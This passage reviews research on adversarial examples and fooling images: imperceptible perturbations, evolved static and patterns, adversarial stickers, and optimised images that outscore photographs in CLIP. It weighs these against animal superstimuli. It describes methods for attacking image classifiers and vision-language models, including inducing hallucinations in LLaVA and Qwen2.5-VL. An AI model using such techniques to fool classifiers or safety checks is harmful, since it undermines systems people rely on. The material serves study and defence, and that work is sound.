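With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score for an AlexNet-sized picture of 150,528 values moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5.

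If every value still changes by 0.007 but a coin toss decides each sign, most of the contributions cancel. What remains typically grows only with the square root of the number of values, so the score moves by about 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or 0.03. That is 388 times less than with the earlier signs.

Suppose that S measures how far "gibbon" is ahead of "panda", that these are the only two classes, and that "panda" starts 5 ahead. The confidence in "panda" is then 0.993, and it is still 0.993 after the coin-toss noise. After the directed change, "gibbon" is 5.5 ahead, with a confidence of 0.996. The four-pixel classifier is much safer because it has so few pixels to change. "Dog" leads "cat" by 534.7 there, and moving all four pixels by 8 steps in the best directions reduces that lead by only 57.

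Networks like AlexNet also replace negative results with zero, but as long as the same results stay negative, everything else is a weighted sum, so the network is piecewise linear. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) give this as the reason to expect the argument to carry over to these networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also have some direct evidence for it. When they moved a digit steadily further in the gradient-sign direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer held over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

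### What the sum leaves out

Tanay and Griffin found this argument unconvincing because it accounts for the change in the score but not the size of the original score. A natural picture's score is also a sum over all the pixels, so if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, it grows with the size of the picture too, and the ratio of the change to the original score stays the same. In the worked example, the panda's lead of 5 was an assumption. If the lead had been 500, a shift of 10.5 would not have changed the classifier's answer.

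They tested this by enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. The pictures had more than 50 times as many pixels, but the change that fooled the classifier was just as visible as before. They also invented two classes that a linear classifier handles perfectly. Each picture has random static in its left half, while its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half. Pushing a black picture into the other class turns its right half grey and then white, at which point it really belongs to that class. So a long weighted sum is not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the direction of the weights also matters.

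Their own explanation concerns the decision boundary, the set of pictures where two classes tie. Photographs occupy a thin sheet of image space. Training determines where the boundary crosses that sheet but constrains the angle of the crossing much less. In a simplified example, each picture has only two values, u and v. Every panda has u = −1, every gibbon has u = 1, and v is always 0. A classifier that uses the score u gets them all right, and so does one that uses u + 10v. A panda must move a full unit to reach the first classifier's boundary, but only 1/√101, about 0.1, to reach the second's, and nearly all of that shorter movement is in v. Test photographs could not reveal the difference, because v is 0 in those as well as in the training pictures.

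Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted explanation for adversarial examples. They report an experiment in which removing the features that varied least barely made a classifier harder to fool, which counts somewhat against Tanay and Griffin's account. They also thought there was too little evidence to reject the linear account. The two accounts are compatible, since many tiny changes can add up to move an image across a nearby boundary. The boundary does seem to be closer in some directions than in others. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance to the boundary along successive directions, starting with the nearest boundary point, and found that this distance grows fastest over the first few. Another proposal is that classifiers use patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see.

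### Why one change fools several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves with no pictures in common and trained separate networks on each. Changes just big enough to fool a network trained on one half raised the error rate of a network trained on the other half only to 5.9%. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size.

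Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested whether pictures altered to fool one network also fool others. They used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The altered pictures fooled a second network 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. But these changes averaged about 23 steps out of 255, far more than the change to the panda. Changes of less than 2 steps fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. Even when a second network was fooled, it almost never gave the wrong label chosen for the first, unless the change was made to fool several networks at once.

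Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by supposing that all these networks resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. The networks would then have similar weights and so similar gradients, and the same change would push them all the same way. This fits the digits fairly well, since a deep network and a simple linear classifier that both got an altered digit wrong gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The explanation fits badly on ImageNet, where Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other, although their decision boundaries lined up well.

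The alignment of boundaries is probably the better explanation. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far a digit has to move in an adversarial direction before a network changes its answer. The average was 1.64 units, and a second network's boundary was typically 0.32 units from the first one's. A change that goes a little past the first boundary will usually cross the second too, which would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' changes transferred so much better once enlarged.

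Changes in many different directions can also fool a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues proved that if a change needs only a fraction α of the gradient's full effect, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work. If a fifth of the effect is enough, for example, up to 25 directions will work. For one pair of networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per digit that fooled the first network, about 25 of which also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type that includes AlexNet, an average of 15 directions fooled the first network and about 2 of those also fooled the second.

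The networks also don't have to work alike inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function by different internal means. Any picture that fools one must fool the other, but tampering with one network's internal numbers usually won't have the same effect on the other. Real networks only approximate this, some pairs more closely than others. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends on what the two models share, such as their basic architecture or training data. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that changes made to fool neural networks also fool older classifiers that use features people designed by hand.

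The overlapping features that Gorton and Lewis blame could also be one of the causes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built synthetic cases in which they controlled the overlap, and found that overlap alone was enough to make a network vulnerable.

Adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a version of the digits on which they failed to transfer between two simple types of classifier, even though both were accurate and easy to fool directly. When changes do transfer between networks that shared no training pictures, the cause must be something else the networks share, such as the task, the kind of data or the training method.

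### Is the altered panda a superstimulus?

GoogLeNet's label "gibbon" is a response to a natural object, the gibbon. The altered panda picture is artificial, and it is certainly the wrong object for that response, because people can see that it still shows a panda.

A superstimulus must also draw a stronger response than the real thing, and 99.3% does not establish that. It is tempting to compare it with the 57.7% that the original photograph got, but that was a response to a panda as a panda. The relevant comparison is with photographs of gibbons, and it has to use logits. Suppose a good photograph of a gibbon gets a logit of 20 for "gibbon" and 18 for "siamang", a close relative, with everything else far behind. Its confidence is 0.88. Suppose the altered panda gets 12 for "gibbon" and 7 for "panda". Its confidence is 0.993, although its gibbon logit is much lower. (These logits are invented.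 The two published confidences are consistent with this case and with the opposite one.)

The fast gradient sign method pushes a picture away from its correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one, and "gibbon" was the label that then scored highest. One case study suggests that a wrong label can win partly because the network loses its evidence for the right one. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an expert traced how a network came to label an altered panda a guenon monkey. The network no longer detected a panda's face, and it responded to a dark strip with a bright strip on either side, which is a recognisable mark of a guenon's face. The paper's 2020 version traces the failure further back, finding that the network missed a boundary between black and white and so missed the panda's ear. The strip is somewhat like the robin's red feathers, a cue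 that works without the animal. The missing ear has no counterpart in the gull experiments, where the dummies worked by adding to the chick's response.

Wrong labels are often close to the correct one, too. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that 55% of the adversarial examples made from photographs of primates were labelled as another primate, and that the new label was often among the network's top five guesses for the original. In such cases, the change may have done little more than move an already likely label into first place. Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich examples are better evidence that a network's answer can end up far from the truth, because they chose that label in advance and produced it from many kinds of photographs.

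Premise 2 is that trained classifiers respond strongly to inputs far from the things their concepts refer to. Adversarial examples support this well if "strongly" means with high confidence and "far" means that nobody would mistake the picture for a gibbon or an ostrich. They provide much less evidence about image space as a whole, because each one is very close to a natural picture.

The premise also isn't true of every classifier that learns. In the worked example of peak shift, the response died away with distance from the rewarded stimulus, whereas a weighted sum keeps rising as long as the picture moves in the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a small network of units that, like the pigeon model's curves, respond only near a particular point. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered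 digits. Such units generalise poorly, and when they tried to build deeper networks with enough of this drop in response to resist altered pictures, all had high error rates on their training data.

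## Unrecognisable images classified with near certainty

Adversarial examples test a classifier only on images close to real pictures. Nguyen and colleagues searched much further away for the images that a network labels most confidently, hoping that these would be recognisable pictures of the objects. Most of them looked like static or abstract patterns.

### Breeding images for a classifier

The experiments used two trained networks. One was a freely available copy of AlexNet, whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs. The other was LeNet, a small network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits.

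The search works like selective breeding. The computer keeps one champion image for each class. At each step it picks a champion at random, makes random changes to it and runs the network on the result. The altered image replaces the champion of any class for which the network gives it higher confidence than it gave the champion.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, an image is a list of pixel values, which start out random and mutate independently, so the results look like static. In the indirect encoding, an image is a small formula that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so one mutation can change many pixels at once. A sine wave in the formula makes a pattern repeat down the picture, and a bell curve makes the left half mirror the right. The indirect encoding can also produce recognisable pictures of objects. Visitors to the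 website Picbreeder had used it to breed such pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name its breeder gave it.

The searches reached these median confidences:

| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Patterned | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
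| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterned | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static did badly on AlexNet by this measure, but it still produced confidence of 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterned images did about as well as real photographs. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and 86.7% on the ones it labelled correctly.

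The researchers also used gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and continuing until AlexNet's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. These images were mostly unrecognisable too. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at each step, with or without blurring the image as well, made the objects easier to recognise but usually lowered the confidence a little.

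The patterned search was least successful for dogs and cats. ImageNet has many more classes of them than of cars, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for how this might matter. The network was trained on more images of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. Or it may be hard to find an image that scores high for "Japanese spaniel" without also scoring high for "Blenheim spaniel". If the second explanation is right, the low confidences don't show that the network responded weakly, because another class with a similar logit lowers the confidence however high the target class's logit is, as with the gibbon and the siamang.

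### What the patterned images contain

The patterned images usually share some features with the class the network assigns them. The "starfish" combines a watery blue with orange, the "baseball" is white with red stitches, and the "remote control" has buttons laid out in a grid. Nguyen and colleagues say that people would not come up with these labels unprompted but can often see the reason for a label once they know it. A few images, such as those for "matchstick" and "sunglasses", resemble the object. Images that LeNet classifies as the digit 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those it classifies as 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

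An image can get a high confidence with only the features that set its class apart from the others, without everything that a typical member has. Each class also seems to have several sets of such features. One run of the search found the same sort of image for three kinds of lizard, while another run found a different sort for the same three.

Many of the images repeat one element many times. This could have been a side effect of the encoding, which favours repetition, so the researchers removed some of the copies by hand. In many images, this slightly lowered the network's confidence, which means the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. A network that had learned the structure of a fox should give a lower score to a picture with many pairs of fox ears than to a picture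 with one.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995, and a lead of 6 gives 0.9975. Removing copies could therefore reduce an image's lead by 40% and hardly change its confidence.

### How far the images fool a second network

Nguyen and colleagues ran their transfer tests with patterned images. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, but both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1% of the images. Transfer was weaker between different designs. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet's label for 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet's label for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would produce agreement about 0.1% of the time, so the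 networks must share some of what the search exploits.

Averaging the confidence of several networks did not solve the problem. The researchers evolved images to raise the mean confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, they had images classified with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Images that look like noise seem to transfer less well. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed photographs heavily in ways that kept a network's original label. The objects turned into coloured noise, but the network's confidence stayed near 100%. A second ImageNet network gave the original label to only about 10% of these images, and to none of the most heavily changed ones. For digits the figure was about 97%, perhaps because the changes preserved more of the digit's shape.

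### Adding a class for fooling images

Training LeNet to label fooling images as such did not stop new ones from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class of 6,000 patterned fooling images to MNIST, retrained the network and evolved new images to fool it. They repeated this until they had fifteen networks, adding 1,000 new fooling images each time. Median confidence in the new images sometimes fell, once to 72.52%, but it was 99.15% for the last network, even though fooling images made up a quarter of its training set.

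The same remedy worked much better on ImageNet. The researchers added a class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the usual number for a class. One round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in new patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

However, the retrained network had probably learned to recognise the style of images produced by one encoding. When the researchers tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it classified 45 of them as fooling images. Recognising that style gives little protection against fooling images made in some other way.

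Training on other non-examples doesn't necessarily prevent fooling either. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a network trained with a varied set of non-digits still detected digits in images that meant nothing to people. The paper treats "rubbish class examples" and "distal adversarial examples" as other names for fooling images.

### Why confidence can be high far from any photograph

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to discriminative training, in which a network learns only to tell the given classes apart. Such a network divides all of image space among its classes, and the region it assigns to "lion" can be much larger than the part that lions occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high confidence even if it is far from any image of a lion. The softmax makes the confidences sum to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these".

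The lack of a "none of the above" option can't be the whole explanation, because a network with 1,000 classes could give static a confidence of 0.001 in each. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this more directly by giving a deep digit-recognition network 10,000 samples of random noise, without searching for ones that would fool it. They counted any confidence above 0.5 as an error. The error rate was 98.35%, and the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 92.8%. When they replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, which allows the network to reject all ten, the error rate fell only to 68%.

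The rest of the explanation is that scores keep growing with distance. Take a classifier with two classes, "lion" and "bus", and let the lion's lead be a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x + b. Multiplying every pixel value by a factor α multiplies the weighted part of the lead by α as well, so the confidence in "lion" becomes

$$P_{\text{lion}}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\alpha\, w \cdot x + b)\big)}$$

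Suppose that w · x is 0.05 for some piece of static, and that b is −0.1. The classifier's confidence in "lion" is then 0.49, which is close to even. Multiplying the static by ten raises the confidence to 0.60, and multiplying it by a hundred raises it to 0.993, although the static is no more like a lion than before. If w · x had been negative, the confidence in "bus" would have approached 1 instead. The only exception is static for which w · x is exactly zero, which is very rare.

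Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in deep networks. A ReLU network is one that, like AlexNet, replaces negative results with zero. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset. Scaling an input up moves it outwards along a straight line. The line can't re-enter a region it has left, because the regions have no dents, so it must eventually enter one and stay there for good. From then on the two-class argument applies, and the class whose score rises fastest pulls away from all the others. For almost any input x, some class k therefore satisfies

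$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{\exp f_k(\alpha x)}{\sum_{r} \exp f_r(\alpha x)} = 1$$

where f_k is the logit of class k. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which would be very odd in a trained network. For networks whose units respond only near particular points, like the curves in the pigeon model, Hein and colleagues proved the opposite. Far from the training data, the confidences of all the classes become nearly equal.

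The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixel values can't exceed full brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up random static before a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. They then reduced every value above 1 (full brightness) to 1, which made the inputs valid pictures. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these pictures.

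Goodfellow and colleagues' noise also went beyond the valid range. They drew it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and about two thirds of such values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Random noise within that range has a weaker effect on its own. In Hein and colleagues' tests, the average confidence in the top class was 0.46 for a digit network and 0.83 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they searched for higher confidence among the images close to each noise image, the average rose to 1.000 for both networks.

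### Two ways to lower the confidence

Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on batches that were half noise, penalising any confidence in the noise. On CIFAR-10 this brought average confidence on fresh noise down to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, but a search nearby still found noise images that averaged 0.985. They then trained on the noise image near each sample that received the highest confidence. After that, the search reached only 0.112, and the error rate on real photographs did not rise. However, confidence on photographs from a related collection was still 0.764, and scaling up the noise still produced high confidence, although the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

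Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a generative model instead, which also learns how probable each picture is. One could then ignore a confident label if the picture was very improbable. In 2015 such models couldn't handle anything as large as ImageNet. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) later showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this check can fail even with better models. A model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test pictures.

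A different design did work on digits. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate generative model for each digit and chose the label whose model best accounted for the picture. They also added a constant to even out the confidences when no model fits. Starting from noise, they could make unrecognisable images that pushed both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which had learned from altered digits with their correct labels, above 90% confidence, but they could not do this with their own design. Its accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 was only 54%, against about 91% for Hein and colleagues' ordinary network. Discriminative training doesn't constrain how a network classifies images far from the photographs, but it has been much better at classifying the photographs.

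### Later networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, and one might hope that better networks are harder to fool. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both of the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and on two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. (ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the type of network that language models use.) They also devised a simpler search. It starts from a black image and changes one colour value of one pixel at a time, keeping the change if the confidence rises. The final images are nearly blank, with at most about 4% of the image changed. The median confidences were:

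| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, original length | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterned, 50,000 trials per class | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static, original length | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, 50,000 trials per class | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Nearly blank, 50,000 trials per class | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

AlexNet seemed to resist static mostly because the original search was too short. That search tried about 8,000 images per class, and with 50,000 the static did slightly better than the patterns. The transformer was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static. Adding a class for fooling images mostly failed, and nearly blank images still reached a median confidence of 97% or more on all three networks. But this retraining adjusted only the last layer, so it was a weaker remedy than the one that had previously worked on ImageNet.

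In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text, and DINOv3, a current model that learns from pictures without labels. DINOv3 turns a picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures should get similar lists. The researchers averaged the lists of 50 photographs for each ImageNet class, then edited a white image to bring its list close to one of these averages. Changing about 0.6% of the image's values made the intended class the closest of 1,000 in 85.8% of cases. The edited images had a higher median similarity to the class average than real photographs did (0.64 against 0.61), but a lower mean (0.54 against 0.58).

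The lack of a "none of these" option can't easily explain this. An image's similarity to the average starfish doesn't depend on any other class, so lowering the scores of other classes can't raise it, and DINOv3 was never trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes.

A classifier may label a nearly blank image a starfish, but a chatbot wouldn't necessarily describe it as one. Models that answer questions about pictures can fail in a different way, by reporting an object that isn't there. *GHOST* (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that cause this error in two such models, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

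### Fooling images beside animal dummies

The patterned images have a fairly close parallel in the animal experiments. The "baseball" image shows red stitching without a ball, much as the tuft of feathers has the robin's red breast without the rest of the bird. Repeating elements in an image resembles adding cues in the gull experiments, where each added cue brought more pecks. In both cases the response seems to depend much more on the presence of the cues than on how they fit together.

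Static has no such parallel, since nearly all the dummies that work on animals keep a recognisable cue. Nguyen and colleagues allow that someone who knows the label may make out a feature of the class in some of the static, but nobody would name the class without knowing the label. A white image with a few coloured dots offers even less to recognise. The network may be responding to a real cue that people can't see, or to something unrelated to the class. Borji's noise images transfer poorly between ImageNet networks, which suggests the second explanation, since a real cue for the class ought to work on more than one network.

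The contrast may be partly due to how thoroughly people have searched. Ross-Smith's chicks saw a handful of models, all designed by someone with a theory about what chicks like. Nobody has tried 50,000 random patterns on a gull chick and kept every change that made it peck faster. The failure to find static-like dummies that work on animals is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

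## Whether optimised images draw a stronger response than real ones

An optimised image is a superstimulus for a classifier only if it draws a stronger response than the best real images. A network that labels static a lion may respond no more strongly to the static than to a photograph of a lion. The nearly blank images that fooled DINOv3, for example, drew about as strong a response as real photographs.

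### Measures with room at the top

Confidence is a poor measure for comparing optimised images with real ones, because a good photograph can already score close to the maximum of 1. Logits, the outputs of the units in the network's last layer, have no maximum. Researchers can also record the output of a unit in any earlier layer, called its activation. A high logit for "goldfish" means less if the other classes' logits rose too.

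Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, compared how strongly real and optimised images activated individual network units. For each unit, they recorded the highest activation across 1.43 million ImageNet photographs. They then optimised images for the same unit. A generator turned lists of numbers into pictures, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the lists whose pictures activated the unit most. The search used only the unit's output and was limited to 10,000 tries.

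One of the units Xiao and Kreiman tested was the "goldfish" output of a copy of AlexNet. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs gave it an activation of 30.67, and the best of all 1.43 million, a picture of a goldfish, gave it 40.55. The best bred image gave it 72.42. Xiao and Kreiman call an image that beats every photograph a "super stimulus". They tested 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, and the bred images reliably drew a stronger response than the best photograph in 26 of the 28 layers.

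This is a cleaner result than any of the gull experiments, because the comparison was with the best of more than a million real pictures rather than with a piece of card. However, 72.42 is the score for "goldfish" alone, so it doesn't show how far "goldfish" was ahead of the other classes. The generator had also learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs, which restricted the images the search could reach, so the result doesn't show how high static would score.

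### A sticker against a toaster

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, ran a test on classifiers similar to the experiments with real and dummy eggs. They optimised a sticker to make a network classify a photograph as "toaster" wherever the sticker appeared in it, at any size or angle. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster instead. They tried 400 photographs at each size, and the sticker produced the "toaster" label far more often than the real toaster did, even with a network that had not been used to make the sticker.

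"Adversarial Patch" also describes a test with a printed sticker designed to make a network see a toaster. The network labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and when the sticker was placed beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99%. The sticker plainly drew a stronger response than the banana, which was still in view, but the two confidences differ by only two percentage points.

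Brown and colleagues think the cause is that each ImageNet photograph has one correct label, even if it contains several things. The network therefore learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and optimisation can produce something more conspicuous than any real object. Their control was a single picture of a toaster, though, and a better picture might have narrowed the gap.

An optimised pattern can also strengthen the response to the right object. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) optimised patches to make the correct label more likely. On ImageNet photographs degraded in 15 ways, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised a network's accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. They also optimised the paintwork of a jet in a flight simulator, and classifiers recognised it more reliably than the same jet in its ordinary colours, even in simulated snow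 and fog. This resembles painting white stripes on the card gull's bill, which adds a cue that strengthens the response to the same object.

### Scores in CLIP

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from pictures paired with captions. It turns a picture x into one list of numbers, f(x), and a caption t into another of the same length, g(t). The score for the pair is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

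$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), for example, score 0.8. A picture's score for one caption doesn't depend on the other captions. Real pictures never come near the maximum of 1. According to Salvatore and colleagues, a photograph typically scores about 0.3 with a matching caption such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25 with the same caption.

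Optimised images draw a much stronger response than real ones. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP with the titles of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, and noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18. A single unrecognisable image scored about 0.54 with all ten titles, higher than any of the paintings scored with its own title. Another image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 1,249 of the 1,250 test photographs of those classes (99.92%).

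The highest-scoring image doesn't have to look like noise. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from a picture of sunflowers, used the same ten titles, and reached an average score of nearly 0.66 with an image about as clear as the original.

Part of this advantage comes from a quirk of CLIP called the modality gap. The lists for pictures and the lists for captions occupy separate regions, and training never brings them fully together. A toy version with three numbers per list shows why this matters. Let the first number be something that all captions share, the second something that all photographs share, and the third the content, positive for bedrooms and negative for goldfish:

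| Item | List | Score with "bedroom" | Score with "goldfish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption "bedroom" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | | |
| Caption "goldfish" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | | |
| Photograph of a bedroom | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Optimised image | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The optimised image has no content. It scores higher than the photograph of the bedroom, and higher than a photograph of a goldfish, only because it is more like a caption. Photographs can't score as high because they all have the second number, which no caption has.

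Freiberger and colleagues tested this explanation by moving CLIP's two regions partway together. The image that had outscored 99.92% of the photographs then outscored only 3.2%. When they searched again using the adjusted model, the new image still outscored 63.2%. The gap therefore accounts for a good part of the advantage, but the rest remains when the gap is partly closed. They also found that optimised images can outscore photographs in BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same kind.

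These results show that, in CLIP at least, some optimised images draw a much stronger response than real ones. This fills a gap in the evidence for premise 2, about strong responses to the wrong inputs, because confidence alone could not rule out that optimised images only match real ones.

### Measuring everything a network calls a cat

A single image that beats the photographs could be a rare freak. Salvatore and colleagues wanted to know how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as

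$$PM = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\,\}$$

where D is the number of pixel values, p(c | x) is the network's confidence in c, and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. Nobody can list such a set, so they sampled it by moving up the pixel gradient, with fresh static for each sample. The search resets any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and it stops as soon as the confidence passes the threshold.

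They then asked how many directions the samples vary along. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. With three directions, the ratio is 3 if the variances are equal and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. Variances of 6, 3 and 1 give 10² / (36 + 9 + 1), or about 2.2, so the samples vary along roughly two directions.

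Their second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% further, and in 500 dimensions about 0.14% further. Unless the sample is enormous, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its results are lower bounds.

On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, the manifolds of an ordinary network had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. By the second measure, the network's manifolds scored at least 500 and the photographs about 20.

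The figure of 3,060 is less informative than it looks, because static already has a very high participation ratio. A million pictures of pure static, never processed by any network, would have a measured ratio of about 3,063, and exactly 3,072 with infinitely many samples. If each search changes its picture only a little, the samples keep the variety of the static they started from. If the searches had started from plain coloured rectangles, which vary along just three directions, the ratio would probably have been far lower.

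The more meaningful finding is that the searches were short. A small change to almost any image of static produces something the network confidently classifies as a cat. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The search started from a photograph of another class and could move only along a few randomly chosen directions. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions, fewer than 72 directions were enough to reach 50% confidence in any class. By a standard argument about when two flat spaces must meet, this implies that the set of images confidently assigned to each class has a dimension above 3,000.

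None of this shows that the CIFAR-10 static is a superstimulus. The search stops at a confidence of 0.9, which real photographs of cats also reach and usually exceed. Ordinary networks often assign a confidence of 0.95 or more to photographs they label correctly.

### A caption that means nothing

CLIP provides the stronger comparison because Salvatore and colleagues set its threshold at a score of 0.6, about twice what a matching photograph gets. They found images that reached this threshold but look like static. Each image has 150,528 values, and the manifolds for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimensionality) above 135,000, compared with about 20 for photographs of such scenes.

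They also ran the search with the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which no photograph can match because it doesn't refer to anything. The search still reached 0.6, and the manifold was as large as the one for "bedroom". Its samples also look like static.

The manifold for the caption "kjdbfkw" is as big as the one for the bedroom caption, so the size must come from something that has little to do with bedrooms. A distorted concept of bedrooms, spread over vast numbers of unrelated pictures, could explain the bedroom result alone, but CLIP can hardly have a distorted concept of kjdbfkw. One possible cause is that small changes to static can easily move a picture's list in any direction. Another is the part that all captions share, as in the toy example, since gibberish is still a caption.

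CLIP does have some concept of a bedroom, or at least of *Guernica*, because it gave each of the ten paintings its highest score with the right title. That ability shows in how it ranks real pictures, and static could get a high score without using it. Chen and colleagues report something that points the same way. Turning their optimised images grey cut the scores by 63.2% on average, while the original images lost only 8.5%. If an optimised image scored well because it had the features by which CLIP recognises a real picture, one would expect it to survive the loss of colour about as well. (The evidence is weak, because a finely tuned image might lose its score after almost any alteration.)

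Some results suggest that the meaning of the caption still matters. Freiberger and colleagues' image for the ten paintings scored only 0.24 with the caption "Random noise image", less than half its score with the titles, so it doesn't match every caption. They also tuned images to half of the terms under "dog", and these images scored nearly as well with the other half. But this could just mean that CLIP gives captions about dogs similar lists of numbers, so an image whose list is close to one of them will be close to the rest, whether or not it contains anything doglike.

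If the "bedroom" static also scored near 0.6 with the gibberish caption and with "a photo of a kitchen", the search would have found images that CLIP matches to captions in general. Until someone reports those scores, the control is better evidence that the response bypasses the concept than that the concept is faulty. The static still meets the three conditions for a superstimulus of "bedroom", since it is artificial and scores higher than real bedrooms. But unlike a widowbird's lengthened tail, which exaggerates a real feature, the static doesn't exaggerate anything about bedrooms.

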